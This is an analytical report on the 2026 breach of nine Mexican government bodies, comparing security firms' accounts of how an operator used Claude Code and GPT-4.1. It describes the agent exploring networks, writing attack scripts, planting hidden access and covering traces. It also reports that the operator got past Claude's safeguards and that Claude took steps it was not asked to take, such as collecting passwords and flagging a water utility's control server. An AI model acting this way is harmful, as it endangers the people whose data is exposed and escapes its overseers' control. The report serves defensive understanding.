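# How one operator used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 in the 2026 Mexican government breach

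## What was breached, and what do the agencies say?

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an unidentified operator (the person, or possibly the few people, who directed the attack) broke into the computer networks of at least nine Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and four state governments. The operator reportedly copied hundreds of millions of records on people and companies, using two commercial AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Code worked on the intrusion itself, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 processed data from machines the operator had already reached. The Israeli security startup Gambit Security came across the operator's own records of the work and published a first account in late February 2026 and a technical report in April. The ​counts of victims and stolen records in the press come from Gambit.

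### Chatbots, agents and the units of the story

A chatbot replies in text, then waits for the person to type again. An agent takes actions in steps and uses the result of each step to choose the next. Claude Code is an agent for programmers that can run commands on a computer as well as write. For example, it can run a program, read the error message, change a line and try again. It can work the same way on somebody else's computer if the operator has access.

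The operator used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, through an API to work through data from hundreds of servers. An API lets a program send requests to the model without anyone typing them. Many news reports loosely call GPT-4.1 ChatGPT, which is the app and website where people chat with OpenAI's models.

Accounts of the attack count prompts, AI-executed commands and sessions. A prompt is one instruction the operator typed to the AI, an AI-executed command is one instruction the AI ran on a computer, and a session is one continuous working period with Claude Code. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of Gambit's technical report, gives 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands over 34 sessions, or roughly five commands per prompt.

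### When it happened

Published accounts disagree about how long the campaign lasted, mostly because they count from different points. The first news story, written by Bloomberg and carried by Claims Journal as *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), says the activity began in December and lasted about a month. The later accounts say it continued until mid-February. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, a security firm's digest of recent cases, calls it a two-month campaign, a reasonable rounding of seven or eight weeks. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* gives two and a half months, which is right only if the count starts at the beginning of December or includes some of the preparation. According to SOCRadar, preparation began in November 2025, when the operator set up the project and wrote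 prompts before touching any live system.

### The nine bodies

SOCRadar lists what the operator got from each victim under the heading "What Was Taken", but several entries describe control of a machine or an account system and don't mention copied files.

| Body | Records reportedly copied out | Other access reported |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, the federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records; 52 million directory records | Login credentials for the whole network; 305 servers |
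| INE, the national electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Tens of millions more, by estimate, within reach |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records; hundreds of judicial records | Thousands of employee credentials |
| Mexico City health department | None listed | An email server |
| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records; 3.6 million property owner records; millions of population registry entries | None listed |
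| Jalisco | 50,000 patient records; 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | The system that runs the state's virtual servers; 37 database servers; hidden software for keeping access at 20 state agencies |
| Michoacán | 2.28 million property records | 2,000 user accounts with readable passwords |
| Tamaulipas | None listed | The directory that controls user accounts and permissions |
| SADM, Monterrey's water utility | 3,500 procurement records; 5,000 vendor bid records | None listed; attempts to go further largely failed |

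The breaches varied in depth. The operator reportedly could move freely through SAT's network. At Monterrey's water utility, the operator tried to move deeper but mostly failed, which SOCRadar attributes to better patching and stricter password management. Tamaulipas and the Mexico City health department are listed only for a compromised system.

The size of an entry is also a poor guide to the harm. In some cases, a row with a company's name and tax number is close to public information. Jalisco's 17,000 records of domestic violence victims are a tiny fraction of the total, but they could put someone in physical danger.

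### Ten agencies and a financial institution, or nine?

Early coverage gave a different number of victims. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted 10 government agencies and a financial institution, for a total of eleven. *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*, a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, lists at least 10 agencies "including one financial institution". Excluding the financial institution from ThaiCERT's count leaves at least nine agencies, which nearly resolves the discrepancy, but Paganini's count still leaves one agency unaccounted for.

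Neither account names the financial institution. The headline count of victims fell, but the number of named victims grew from eight in the February Claims Journal story to nine in SOCRadar's list, which adds the Mexico City health department. Plausibly, the first count was provisional and included victims that Gambit later could not confirm or chose to leave out, but this is only a guess.

The total depends on what counts as one agency. SOCRadar counts Mexico City's registry and health department separately but counts Jalisco once, even though the operator reportedly left hidden software at 20 state agencies there. Nine is the better number to use because each of the nine has a name and an entry that somebody could check. It is a minimum, since SOCRadar says "at least nine".

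### How 195 million taxpayers fit into Mexico

The best-known figure from the breach, 195 million taxpayers, can't be a count of living people, because Mexico has only around 130 million inhabitants, including children.

A record is an entry in a database, and a tax register has entries for more than living individuals. *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* (Valverde, 2026) described the stolen data as covering 195 million "individuals and entities", and the entities would be companies and other organisations. Registers also tend to keep entries for people who have died and firms that have closed, and one taxpayer can have several entries, for instance after a change of address. No public breakdown shows how much each of these adds to the total. Claims Journal refers more loosely to "documents related to 195 million taxpayer records", which leaves it unclear whether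 the operator held the records themselves or files that referred to them.

Paganini wrote that the attack exposed about 195 million identities. Live Science quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as describing "195 million identities and detailed tax records". So the shift from counting entries to counting people began with Gambit rather than with journalists.

The civil registry figure has a worse problem. In the same quotation, Live Science prints "295 civil records (births, deaths, marriages, etc.)", while SOCRadar gives about 220 million. The most likely explanation is a missing "million", since 295 records would hardly be worth mentioning alongside 15.5 million vehicle records. But even 295 million is about a third more than 220 million, and both numbers supposedly come from Gambit's report.

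Even 220 million is hard to reconcile with a city of about nine million people. A civil registry keeps several entries per person for generations, but this figure works out to more than twenty for every current resident. The database may have held copies of records from other parts of the country, or Gambit may have counted every row in every table, including indexes and request logs. Until someone publishes a breakdown, the figure is best taken as a count of database rows.

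The totals also can't be added up to count victims. The large entries in SOCRadar's list add up to roughly 490 million records, but a woman who lives in the State of Mexico, owns a car and a house there and was born in the capital could appear in the tax, vehicle, property and civil files, and probably more than once in some of them. It is reasonable to describe the breach as involving hundreds of millions of records, but it can't have involved hundreds of millions of people.

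Gambit put the stolen data at 150 gigabytes. Spread over 490 million records, that is about 300 characters of plain text each, enough for a name, a tax number, an address and a few more fields. Even if all 150 gigabytes were taxpayer records, each would have fewer than 800 characters. The record counts and the data volume are therefore compatible if most of the stolen data was short rows, but they are harder to reconcile with full tax files or scanned certificates for everyone, unless the operator compressed the data heavily. This check is rough because the 150-gigabyte figure dates from February and the detailed counts from April, and the two may not describe exactly the same files.

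### What the operator reached and what the operator copied

The gap between access and theft is clearest at the electoral institute, INE. The operator reportedly copied 13,800 voter card records from it. The "tens of millions" in SOCRadar's entry, more than a thousand times as many, is an estimate of what the operator could have accessed. The February story in Claims Journal opened with the theft of "a huge trove of sensitive tax and voter information". That matches the later counts for tax data, but on the April figures, the confirmed theft of voter records from the institute was small. Check Point wrote more cautiously that the operator was "reaching" tax records, patient files and electoral infrastructure.

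SOCRadar lists SAT's 305 servers as "accessed", and says elsewhere in the same article that their data went through GPT-4.1 for analysis. This may mean that the operator only read information about the servers' set-up, which is less serious than copying their contents.

At SAT, the count of copied records understates what the operator could do. According to SOCRadar, the operator built a tool inside the tax authority's systems that looked up taxpayers' information live from several government sources, and a second system that used the results to forge official tax certificates. Someone with that live access has little need to copy the database. The forgeries would also contain current, correct details, which makes them harder to spot than ones made from an old leak.

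### Denials and silence

Most of the agencies' known responses date from February 25, 2026, the day the story broke, and Claims Journal summarizes them. INE said it had not identified any breach or unauthorized access in recent months and had strengthened its cybersecurity. The government of Jalisco denied a breach and said only federal networks had been affected. The national digital agency did not comment on the breaches but said cybersecurity was a priority. SAT and the governments of the State of Mexico, Michoacán and Tamaulipas did not immediately comment, and neither did Mexico City's civil registry or the Monterrey utility. The Mexico City health department was not yet on the list of victims.

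INE's statement that it has not identified an intrusion does not rule one out. INE could have missed one, since the operator's instructions to Claude included deleting logs and command history, which an investigator would check first. The 13,800 voter cards may also have been on a system outside INE's network, in which case INE and Gambit could both be right.

Jalisco's denial is harder to reconcile with Gambit's account. Gambit attributes to the state some of the most specific losses on the list, down to the number of database servers, and it's hard to see how an outsider would arrive at such detail by mistake. But Jalisco issued its denial in February, before the April report, so it wasn't responding to those details. The second half of the statement is also odd, because a state government was saying that federal networks had been breached on a day when the federal tax authority had no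 comment and the electoral institute had found nothing.

Two months earlier, SAT had denied a breach claim unrelated to what Gambit described. Mexico Business News' *SAT Denies Claims of Data Breach* (2025) reported on December 30 that somebody was offering 120,000 digital tax receipts for sale on the dark web and claimed to have got them through SAT's mobile invoicing app. SAT denied that anyone had breached the app.

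### The official investigations

Mexico's anticorruption ministry, which also oversees personal data protection, opened investigations into data breaches around this time, but it is uncertain whether any of them concerns this operator.

Particle.news' *Mexico Opens Probe Into Suspected Breach of Public Personal Data* dates the start of the probe to December 31, 2025. The ministry acted on public reports and its own monitoring, kept the process confidential and named no agencies. It could pass its findings to the federal prosecutor's office. Press outlets had named the social security institute IMSS, SAT and a government jobs portal, based on deep-web posts that the ministry did not confirm. MVS's *Advierte Anticorrupción por riesgo en el uso de datos personales* (2026) connects the same alert to a hack of more than 20 public institutions. This does not look much like the AI-aided campaign,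 which was only days old at the time and has a shorter, different list of victims.

In March, Valverde presented the ministry's investigations as a response to the breach that Gambit had described. By Valverde's account, investigators were trying to determine whether outsiders had broken in or insiders had misused their credentials. Particle.news reports the same question for the December proceedings, so Valverde may well have been describing those. But the Bloomberg story in Claims Journal said it was unclear whether the officials' December statement was related to the Claude attack.

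The ministry's annual report covers September 2025 to the end of June 2026, which includes the entire campaign. According to El Economista's *Filtran datos en el IMSS, SAT e Hipotecaria Federal* (2026), the ministry opened 122 investigations and 60 verifications in the public sector over that period and singled out four cases, none of which is the AI-aided breach. One involves SAT, where an employee with authorised access extracted a single taxpayer's data, which then circulated as a sample of data for sale. The ministry and SAT identified the employee, and SAT's internal control office filed a criminal complaint. The other three cases concern an uncertified medical records system at nine national health institutes, an IMSS employee who put a patient database on the internet, and ransomware at the federal mortgage company. The AI-aided breach could be one of the remaining investigations.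 Neither Valverde nor El Economista mentions an arrest over it.

### Whether the data has surfaced

In February it was still unclear what, if anything, the operator had done with the stolen identities, according to Claims Journal. The forged tax certificates show that the operator had a use for the data in mind, but not that anyone bought or used the certificates.

Mexican government data did appear in public during these months, but it came from other incidents that are easy to confuse with this one. At the end of January 2026, in the middle of the campaign, a group called Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from federal, state and party institutions, including SAT. TV Azteca's *Ciberataque filtró datos de instituciones federales, estatales y partidistas en México* (2026) put the number of people affected at more than 36 million. The leak was about fifteen times the volume of data that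 Gambit reported, but its headline number was far smaller because TV Azteca counted people and Gambit counted records.

In June, e-consulta's *Hackean 9 dependencias mexicanas y roban 405 millones de registros, reportan* (2026) reported that nine Mexican agencies had been hacked and 405 million records stolen, under a headline almost identical to the one about Claude. The victims it named were the public health service IMSS-Bienestar, the workers' credit fund Fonacot, the government login system Llave MX, the national university UNAM and SAT. Of these, only SAT is also on Gambit's list.

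Between December 2025 and the following autumn, SAT was named in at least five separate claims of lost data: the invoicing app, the AI-aided breach, Chronus, the June report and the employee. A Mexican tax record offered for sale could have come from any of them or from an older leak. Tracing it to this operator would take more specific evidence, such as a match with files that Gambit recovered.

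## What did Check Point report, and whose evidence does it rest on?

In May 2026 the security company Check Point published two texts that describe the Mexican breach as the work of one person running two commercial AI systems in parallel. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) surveys how criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI that spring, and covers the Mexican breach in a few paragraphs. A shorter post on Check Point's company blog sums up the digest for customers. The digest's page is dated May 26, but the digest probably came out a few days earlier, since Check Point Research (2026) cited it in a news bulletin for the week of May 18 to 24.

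Neither text contains any evidence about the breach that Check Point gathered itself. The facts come from Gambit, and Check Point added an interpretation.

### The facts Check Point repeated

The digest attributes the whole campaign to a single operator and gives the same nine agencies, dates and counts of prompts, commands and sessions as SOCRadar. According to the digest, Claude Code wrote attack code, mapped the victims' networks and extended the operator's access. In parallel, the operator ran data from the servers through GPT-4.1 for automated analysis, then used the results to set tasks for new Claude sessions.

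The blog post covers the same operator, agencies and dates in less detail. It rounds the number of commands to "over 5,000", leaves out the prompts and sessions, and doesn't name the two AI systems the operator used.

Someone who read only the digest could easily mistake the findings for Check Point's own. The blog post credits Gambit by name, but the digest credits only "researchers" who recovered material from the attacker's servers, and its conclusion refers to "the operations we documented in this report". Elsewhere in the digest, Check Point presents its own research, including screenshots from hacker forums, statistics on how companies use AI tools, and security flaws it had found in Claude Code, but it provides no log, screenshot or recovered file for Mexico.

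Check Point and SOCRadar both report 5,317 commands, but both were summarizing Gambit, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the count is correct.

### The interpretation Check Point added

The blog post's strongest claim is that AI was "the operational core of the attack". Gambit Security (2026) had made a similar claim in February, when it announced that "AI didn't just assist, it functioned as the operational team". Gambit's technical report was more measured, and Thomson Reuters quotes it as calling the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation" in which AI was a primary operational tool. The descriptions are compatible, since a person can direct an attack that software mostly carries out, but Check Point's wording is closer to Gambit's press release than to its technical report.

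Check Point made two claims that go beyond the single breach Gambit described. It wrote that AI-enabled attacks had moved into "routine criminal deployment", and that the operator's two-AI design "is almost certainly being replicated elsewhere". It also called the operator financially motivated, but did not explain why it thought so.

There was little evidence for "routine" in May. Check Point compared the Mexican breach with a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers also used Claude Code. The comparison suggested that criminals had caught up with spies within months. But the digest describes only one other criminal operation that used Claude Code, and there the AI mostly helped maintain the attack tools and sort the results. Two cases are enough to show that criminals have started using Claude Code in their operations, but too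 few to show that this is routine.

Check Point used the word "routine" early, but evidence from later in the year made it a fair description by the autumn. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, described a criminal whose AI agents launched 105 attack projects in six days of September and broke into at least 27 companies. The same month, Anthropic (2026) reported on misuse of its models by financially motivated criminals as well as suspected state-sponsored groups and spyware vendors.

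The claim about replication is narrower and harder to check. Neither Check Point text describes a second intrusion in which one AI broke in while another read the stolen data and passed its findings to the first. The closest later case is in Straiker's October report *CARLIY0S*, which describes a group called CyberCartel using Grok, Kimi and Claude models against Latin American banks. The group combined models from different companies, which is only part of the Mexican design. Check Point had not observed any replication, but "almost certainly" is a reasonable guess because the idea is simple enough that others have probably thought of it.

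Check Point also wrote that every operation in the digest came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or monitoring by AI companies, never through the victims' defences. This fits how Gambit found the Mexican material. But Gambit said in its February announcement that the breach "was already known" and that only the method was new. It did not say who had known. If one of the agencies had noticed the intrusion, Check Point's claim would be wrong about its main example.

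Its comparison with the November 2025 case is better supported. For that campaign, Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other firms can look for in their own data. Independent researchers disputed the disclosure partly for that reason. Gambit published indicators for the Mexican breach, and at least one other firm used them to check its own findings.

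### How the evidence came out

Gambit seems to have found the Mexican breach by chance. According to Claims Journal, its researchers were testing new ways to monitor what hackers do online when they found publicly accessible evidence of several recent or ongoing attacks. One set of evidence contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems.

Live Science dates Gambit's first blog post to February 24, 2026. The Bloomberg story and Gambit's funding announcement followed the next day. Dragos, a security firm that specialises in industrial systems, says in *AI in the Breach* that Gambit recovered the material in late February. That would leave very little time for Anthropic to investigate Gambit's claims and ban the accounts, which it had done by February 25, so Gambit probably found the material somewhat earlier.

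The February announcement refers to nine government institutions in its subheading, but its text gives the total of eleven victims that appeared in early coverage. Unless someone revised the subheading later, the figure of nine was published on the first day and was not a correction made in April.

On April 10, Gambit released the technical report that everyone now cites, after changing it at the request of affected parties. The precise counts come from this version. In February, Gambit had given only "1,000+ prompts".

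Oasis Security had already published its own analysis, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), on April 6, four days before Gambit's full report. Oasis could have drawn on the February coverage, but it could not have copied the details from the full report. Dragos and Trend Micro followed in May, the same month as Check Point.

### Who examined the operator's files

Oasis collected many files from a server the attacker had controlled, including logs of Spanish-language conversations with Claude. According to the logs, the intrusion began on December 27, 2025. Oasis also found extracted records containing personal information, passwords for a regional water system, and data files in a folder whose name refers to the tax authority. It identified some of the data from folder names as well as contents, and folder names are weaker evidence than the files themselves.

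Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, by the company's TrendAI research team, describes a server that the operator had left exposed through poor security. Trend Micro had been tracking the campaign, which it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. The server held conversations between the operator and an AI agent, which showed that six Mexican government bodies had been compromised between December 27 and January 4. Trend Micro noticed that the details matched a news report about the breach, then confirmed the match with the indicators in a later, fuller report.

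Gambit asked Dragos to help analyse one intrusion, at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos reviewed more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. It contributed expertise that Gambit may have lacked, particularly on operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment). But it was working within Gambit's investigation, so it would not necessarily have known if the material Gambit recovered was wrong or incomplete.

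| Firm | Published in 2026 | Material it examined | Victims covered | AI systems named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | February 24; April 10 | The operator's exposed records, including Claude conversations | At least nine government bodies | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 |
| Oasis Security | April 6 | Files and Claude logs from an attacker's server | Federal bodies, Mexico City, Michoacán, Tamaulipas, a utility | Claude |
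| Trend Micro | May | An exposed server, including conversations with the AI agent | Six unnamed government bodies in nine days | Claude |
| Dragos | May | Over 350 files, as part of Gambit's investigation | Monterrey's water utility | Claude and GPT models |
| Check Point Research | May | None of its own on this breach | Nine agencies, from Gambit's account | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 |

The best-supported claim is that somebody used Claude to break into several Mexican government networks, starting in late December. Gambit, Oasis and Trend Micro all read conversations in which this happened, and the dates from Oasis and Trend Micro match to the day. Anthropic, which has its own records of what its users do, told Bloomberg that the user had eventually got past Claude's safeguards, and it had little reason to admit this if it wasn't true.

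There is less evidence for GPT-4.1's role. Oasis and Trend Micro do not mention an OpenAI model. Dragos describes GPT models processing collected data and producing structured output in Spanish, but Dragos was assisting Gambit. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned accounts belonging to the attacker, but said its tools had refused the requests that broke its rules. The claim that two AI systems worked in parallel, which Check Point found most interesting, therefore depends mainly on Gambit. This doesn't make the claim doubtful, because Trend Micro's conversations may cover only the first nine days, and the data processing could have happened later or on another machine.

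The victim count is also only partly corroborated. Trend Micro's six bodies in nine days is compatible with nine over about seven weeks, but Trend Micro doesn't name its six and can't confirm the other three. Oasis' list of targets leaves out Jalisco and the electoral institute, two of the bodies that denied or did not find a breach. Trend Micro also reports that the campaign targeted private companies in finance, aviation and retail across Latin America. The unnamed financial institution in Gambit's first count may be one of these companies, which would explain why a list of government agencies leaves it out.

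The counts of prompts, commands and sessions come from Gambit alone; none of the three other investigations gives any. Oasis estimates the stolen data at about 150 gigabytes, the same as Gambit's February figure, but it doesn't explain how it got that number and may have repeated Gambit's.

Other reports give mixed support to Check Point's claim of a "single operator." Oasis also describes a single attacker, while Trend Micro leaves open whether it was a Spanish-speaking individual or group. Two news outlets interpreted Gambit differently. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* describes a lone hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. One set of conversations is weak evidence of how many people were involved.

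Gambit, Oasis and Trend Micro may also have read copies of the same files, but none of them has published enough to tell. If they did, their agreement is good evidence that Gambit described the files correctly, but weaker evidence that everything in the files happened. An AI agent can report a success it never had, and the operator can believe it. Gambit seems aware of this problem, because in the September report on retailers, Sela listed the AI's own claims separately from stolen data and from compromises that Gambit had verified on live websites. For Mexico, the recovered records are stronger evidence of theft than anything in a chat log.

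A few of Oasis' files may date from after the attacks on the nine agencies, because somebody was apparently still using the server Oasis had examined. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected that server to a later campaign against a Mexican transport organisation. The link was a security certificate (a file that lets a server prove its identity) dated February 27, two days after the breach became news.

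Unit 42 and CloudSEK, a firm that studied another exposed server in 2026, investigated related activity. Both cite Gambit for the original breach, so they don't provide independent evidence of it. Their work helps show what the operator, or somebody similar, did next.

All of this evidence comes from the attacker's side or from the AI companies. No agency has published its own logs, and SC Media reported that SAT and the electoral institute had dismissed the findings. Server records from even one victim would do more to confirm or refute the findings than another firm's analysis of the same conversations.

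### What the firms were selling

Gambit published its research as part of its public launch, when it also announced that it had raised $61 million from Spark Capital, Kleiner Perkins and Cyberstarts. The funding announcement included a section on the Mexican breach, from which Gambit concluded that organisations should stop trying to block every attack and focus on their ability to recover. Gambit sells software that checks whether a company could recover from its backups.

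Gambit's description of the danger reflects the same interest. Live Science quotes Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, as saying the attack "could have just as easily resulted in all data being eliminated", which is the disaster Gambit's product is meant to address. The published accounts describe theft, forgery and hidden access, but not an operator wiping the agencies' databases.

Check Point and other vendors drew different lessons from the breach. Check Point's blog post argues that prevention has to come first and ends with a list of six products. Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial operators, concluded that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that these operators need better monitoring. Portnox, which sells network access control, called the breach "a Portnox Case Study — Written by the Attacker" and invited readers to book a demonstration.

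Four vendors looked at the breach, and each recommended roughly what it makes. That is a better reason to distrust the lessons they drew than the facts they reported. A count of commands is harder to slant, although Gambit still had an interest in presenting its first major finding as historic. Dismissing the evidence because of these interests would be a mistake, since security firms do most of the investigation of incidents like these and nearly all of them have something to sell.

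Some of the firms' findings also contradict the more dramatic version of events. Dragos found that the attempt to break into the water utility's industrial systems had failed, and it warned against hype about AI agents attacking infrastructure on their own. It saw mostly well-documented techniques, applied much faster than usual. Trend Micro reported that the operator supervised the agent, interrupted it when it went off course, and sometimes failed when a victim's security was good. A firm trying to frighten customers would not invent these findings, so they make the rest of both accounts easier to believe.

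### What a sceptic asked

The most specific criticism came from another security firm, CovertSwarm. Its *Claude Jailbroken To Attack Mexican Government Agencies* raised three questions about the February account before Gambit's full report came out.

CovertSwarm first questioned where the passwords came from. Gambit's Simpson had said that AI-written reports specified which internal targets the operator should attack and "what credentials to use". CovertSwarm thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had found valid passwords on the open internet. It suggested that the operator had already stolen them, that Claude was guessing, or that Gambit had used "imprecise marketing language".

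Later evidence supports the first two explanations. Live Science reports that GPT-4.1 produced 2,597 reports from data taken from 305 servers, so a report could contain a password if the stolen data included one. Dragos found that Claude compiled lists of likely passwords for the water utility from defaults and details about the victim, but those guesses failed. CovertSwarm was right that "the AI knew the passwords" would be misleading in either case. It also assumed that Claude wrote the reports, an understandable mistake because Simpson's quote doesn't identify the system.

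CovertSwarm also asked how many of the AI's attack plans the operator had tried. It accepted that some must have worked, given the amount of stolen data, but suspected that the operator generated many plans and picked a few. The April figures show that Claude ran thousands of commands, so it did much more than write plans. But the headline total doesn't separate the commands that achieved something from those that didn't.

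CovertSwarm believed that the operator had broken in by conventional means, without AI's help, and only then brought in Claude. Working inside a network would be much easier for the AI than breaking into one, because it would have real information to work with and a human supplying more.

The other firms disagree with CovertSwarm here, though less clearly than their summaries suggest. Oasis found that the operator used Claude to look for weaknesses in public government websites and to write attacks on their login pages. Trend Micro wrote that the AI agent supported the operation from initial access onwards. But in its more detailed description, the operator's scanning tools found the weak servers, and the agent took over once there was a foothold. Dragos's account of the water utility likewise begins after the initial compromise, when the operator told Claude to explore the internal network.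 The AI probably helped with entry in some cases, but the detailed evidence is much better for what it did once inside.

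## What did Claude Code do in the attack?

Claude Code did much of the technical work once the operator had access to a network. It explored the victims' systems, wrote and fixed attack programs, tried to gain administrator rights and searched databases. SOCRadar reports that Gambit credits Claude Code with about 75% of the remote command execution (running commands on someone else's machine over a network). The operator assigned the tasks and could stop Claude at any point.

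### How an agent works through a task

Claude Code connects Claude, a language model that can only produce text on its own, to a computer. The program passes the operator's prompt to Claude, runs the command Claude sends back, and returns the result so Claude can choose the next one. This repeats until Claude treats the task as finished or the operator interrupts. Trend Micro found this arrangement in the conversations it recovered.

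With a chatbot, a person has to copy the suggested command, run it, and paste any error message back into the chat. They also need to know enough to notice when something goes wrong. An agent does most of this work, so the operator can ask for an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it.

The biggest practical difference from using a chat window is that a failed attempt takes the operator little time or effort. SOCRadar reproduces a log from Gambit's report in which Claude edited an attack script eight times in seven minutes. Most of those versions presumably didn't work, since Claude kept editing. A person doing the same thing through a chat window might have given up after the third or fourth.

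An intrusion in April 2026 suggests how this trial and error works when attackers use a chat window instead of an agent. Unit 42 saw attackers repeatedly fail to copy sensitive files from a Mexican transport organisation, then work through a numbered series of scripts. The attackers' server also hosted a chat interface for language models, and Unit 42 concluded that the models had written the scripts. If so, somebody probably moved them from the chat to the victim's machine by hand. The attackers eventually got the data, so an agent isn't essential for this kind of work, but it saves a lot of labour.

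An agent's mistakes also take effect immediately, while a chatbot's bad suggestion has no effect until someone acts on it. In the September campaign against online retailers, Sela found that an agent's cleanup routine had destroyed one victim's data. The published accounts of the Mexican breach don't describe any similar accident.

### The tasks the operator gave it

Trend Micro gives the most detailed list of Claude's tasks, drawn from conversations that cover the first nine days of the campaign. The other firms describe much the same work.

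| Kind of work | What Claude Code reportedly did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring networks | Scanned internal networks and read logs and settings to learn what each machine was for | Trend Micro, Dragos |
| Writing and correcting tools | Wrote attack scripts for particular systems, tested them and fixed what failed | SOCRadar, Dragos |
| Running commands | Set up connections through compromised servers and used them to work on other machines inside | Trend Micro |
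| Gaining higher access | Looked for known flaws, configuration mistakes and passwords that would give more control | Trend Micro, Check Point Research |
| Keeping access | Installed hidden programs that let the operator return | Trend Micro |
| Finding and copying data | Searched databases for useful tables, then copied and downloaded databases | Trend Micro |
| Explaining | Answered the operator's questions about unfamiliar systems | SOCRadar |

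These are the tasks Claude was assigned, and it did not succeed at every one. Trend Micro says only that Claude "attempted" some of the work on gaining higher access.

Reading files was one of the tasks where Claude helped most. A compromised server holds thousands of lines of program code, settings and logs, which may include a password that a programmer left there years ago. Trend Micro found that Claude could pick out usernames, internal addresses and passwords from this material almost immediately. The work takes little ingenuity, but a person would find it slow and boring and would probably miss things.

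Claude also wrote a lot of code. According to SOCRadar, Gambit recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts and 20 programs that each exploited a different known vulnerability. Dragos says Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside a compromised network. This may be the same program that sent stolen data to GPT-4.1. Dragos also describes a separate program for controlling compromised machines, which went from basic to fully usable within two days.

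Trend Micro argues that this changes what defenders can detect. Security software often recognises an attack by matching files against known hacking tools, and a script that an AI has just written won't match any of them. But according to Trend Micro's own list of tasks, Claude also downloaded and ran several publicly available hacking programs, which security software has a better chance of recognising. Trend Micro therefore goes too far when it says that the agents wrote their own tools "rather than relying on pre-built hacking tools".

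In one case in Gambit's report, Claude found a configuration mistake on a server and proposed several ways to exploit it. According to SOCRadar, Claude then made a change that helped the operator gain full control, and hid signs of the change. The proposals suggest that Claude sometimes stopped to let the operator choose.

At other times Claude went beyond the operator's immediate requests. After the operator gained full control of a civil registry server, Claude took additional steps, including collecting stored password data and covering traces, according to Check Point Research. Check Point Research found these steps consistent with standing guidance the operator had given Claude earlier on how to conduct an attack.

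### Notes from one session to the next

A new Claude Code session doesn't automatically start with everything Claude learned in the previous one, so the user has to explain the project again. This could have been a serious obstacle for an operator with nine victims and 34 sessions.

The operator used written notes to carry work from one session to the next. According to Trend Micro, the operator made a folder for each victim and told Claude to record there what it had done and everything it had found out. A later session could read the folder and continue the unfinished tasks. This let the operator leave one victim for a few days, work on another and come back without remembering the details.

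Programmers use the same method on long projects. One weakness is that a later session is likely to rely on what an earlier one wrote without checking it. If Claude recorded that a password worked when it hadn't, the next session would start from that error. Trend Micro doesn't report a case of this, but it probably happened at least once over the seven weeks.

### The Monterrey water utility

The intrusion at Monterrey's water and drainage utility is the best-documented example of Claude's work at a single victim. Dragos published its findings about the intrusion on May 6, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

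The operator got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between the office systems and the operational technology that runs the utility's equipment. Dragos says that within hours of gaining access to the network, Claude correctly identified the server's purpose and judged it strategically important.

The operator had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude classified the server as valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target. Claude then studied the server's login page, read the manufacturer's documentation and ran two rounds of automated password guessing. Every attempt failed, and the operator went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos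 saw no further evidence of a breach of the control environment. SecurityWeek adds that Dragos also found no sign that the operator had gained any view of the utility's industrial operations.

Claude was following a broad instruction when it pointed out the water utility's control systems. The operator had asked for an intelligence survey of the utility's network, and identifying the most valuable systems is a large part of what such a survey is for. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the page that introduces the full report, makes "what the AI did without being asked" the main point of the case, and it is true that nobody had mentioned water pumps or control systems. But filling in the details of a broad request is less alarming than an AI developing an interest in infrastructure by itself.

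The recognition matters more because this operator, unlike a specialist in industrial systems, apparently would not have known what the server was and might have passed over it. Dragos points out that far more attackers know office networks than industrial ones, so an AI that can identify industrial systems for them could send many more of them towards industrial targets. This seems right to me as a general worry, although a single case can't show how often it will happen.

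Dragos says in its blog post that the operator "did not demonstrate meaningful knowledge" of industrial systems, but says on the page for the full report that the operator had none. The files can support only the first claim, because someone who knew about industrial systems but wanted taxpayer data would have left much the same record.

Dragos also writes that AI helped the operator develop a "viable access pathway" to the industrial systems. "Viable" is too strong, because Claude found a plausible login page to try but the utility's password was good enough to keep it out. Trend Micro saw the same limit at other victims and wrote that AI agents "cannot conjure vulnerabilities and misconfigurations".

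*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, from the water sector's information-sharing body, WaterISAC, says that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated", but make common weaknesses easier and faster to exploit. Some commentary was more dramatic than the findings. In WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Rahul Powar, the head of the security company Red Sift, says that AI tools are lowering the barrier to entry "almost to zero".

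### Did AI supply a new way to attack industrial systems?

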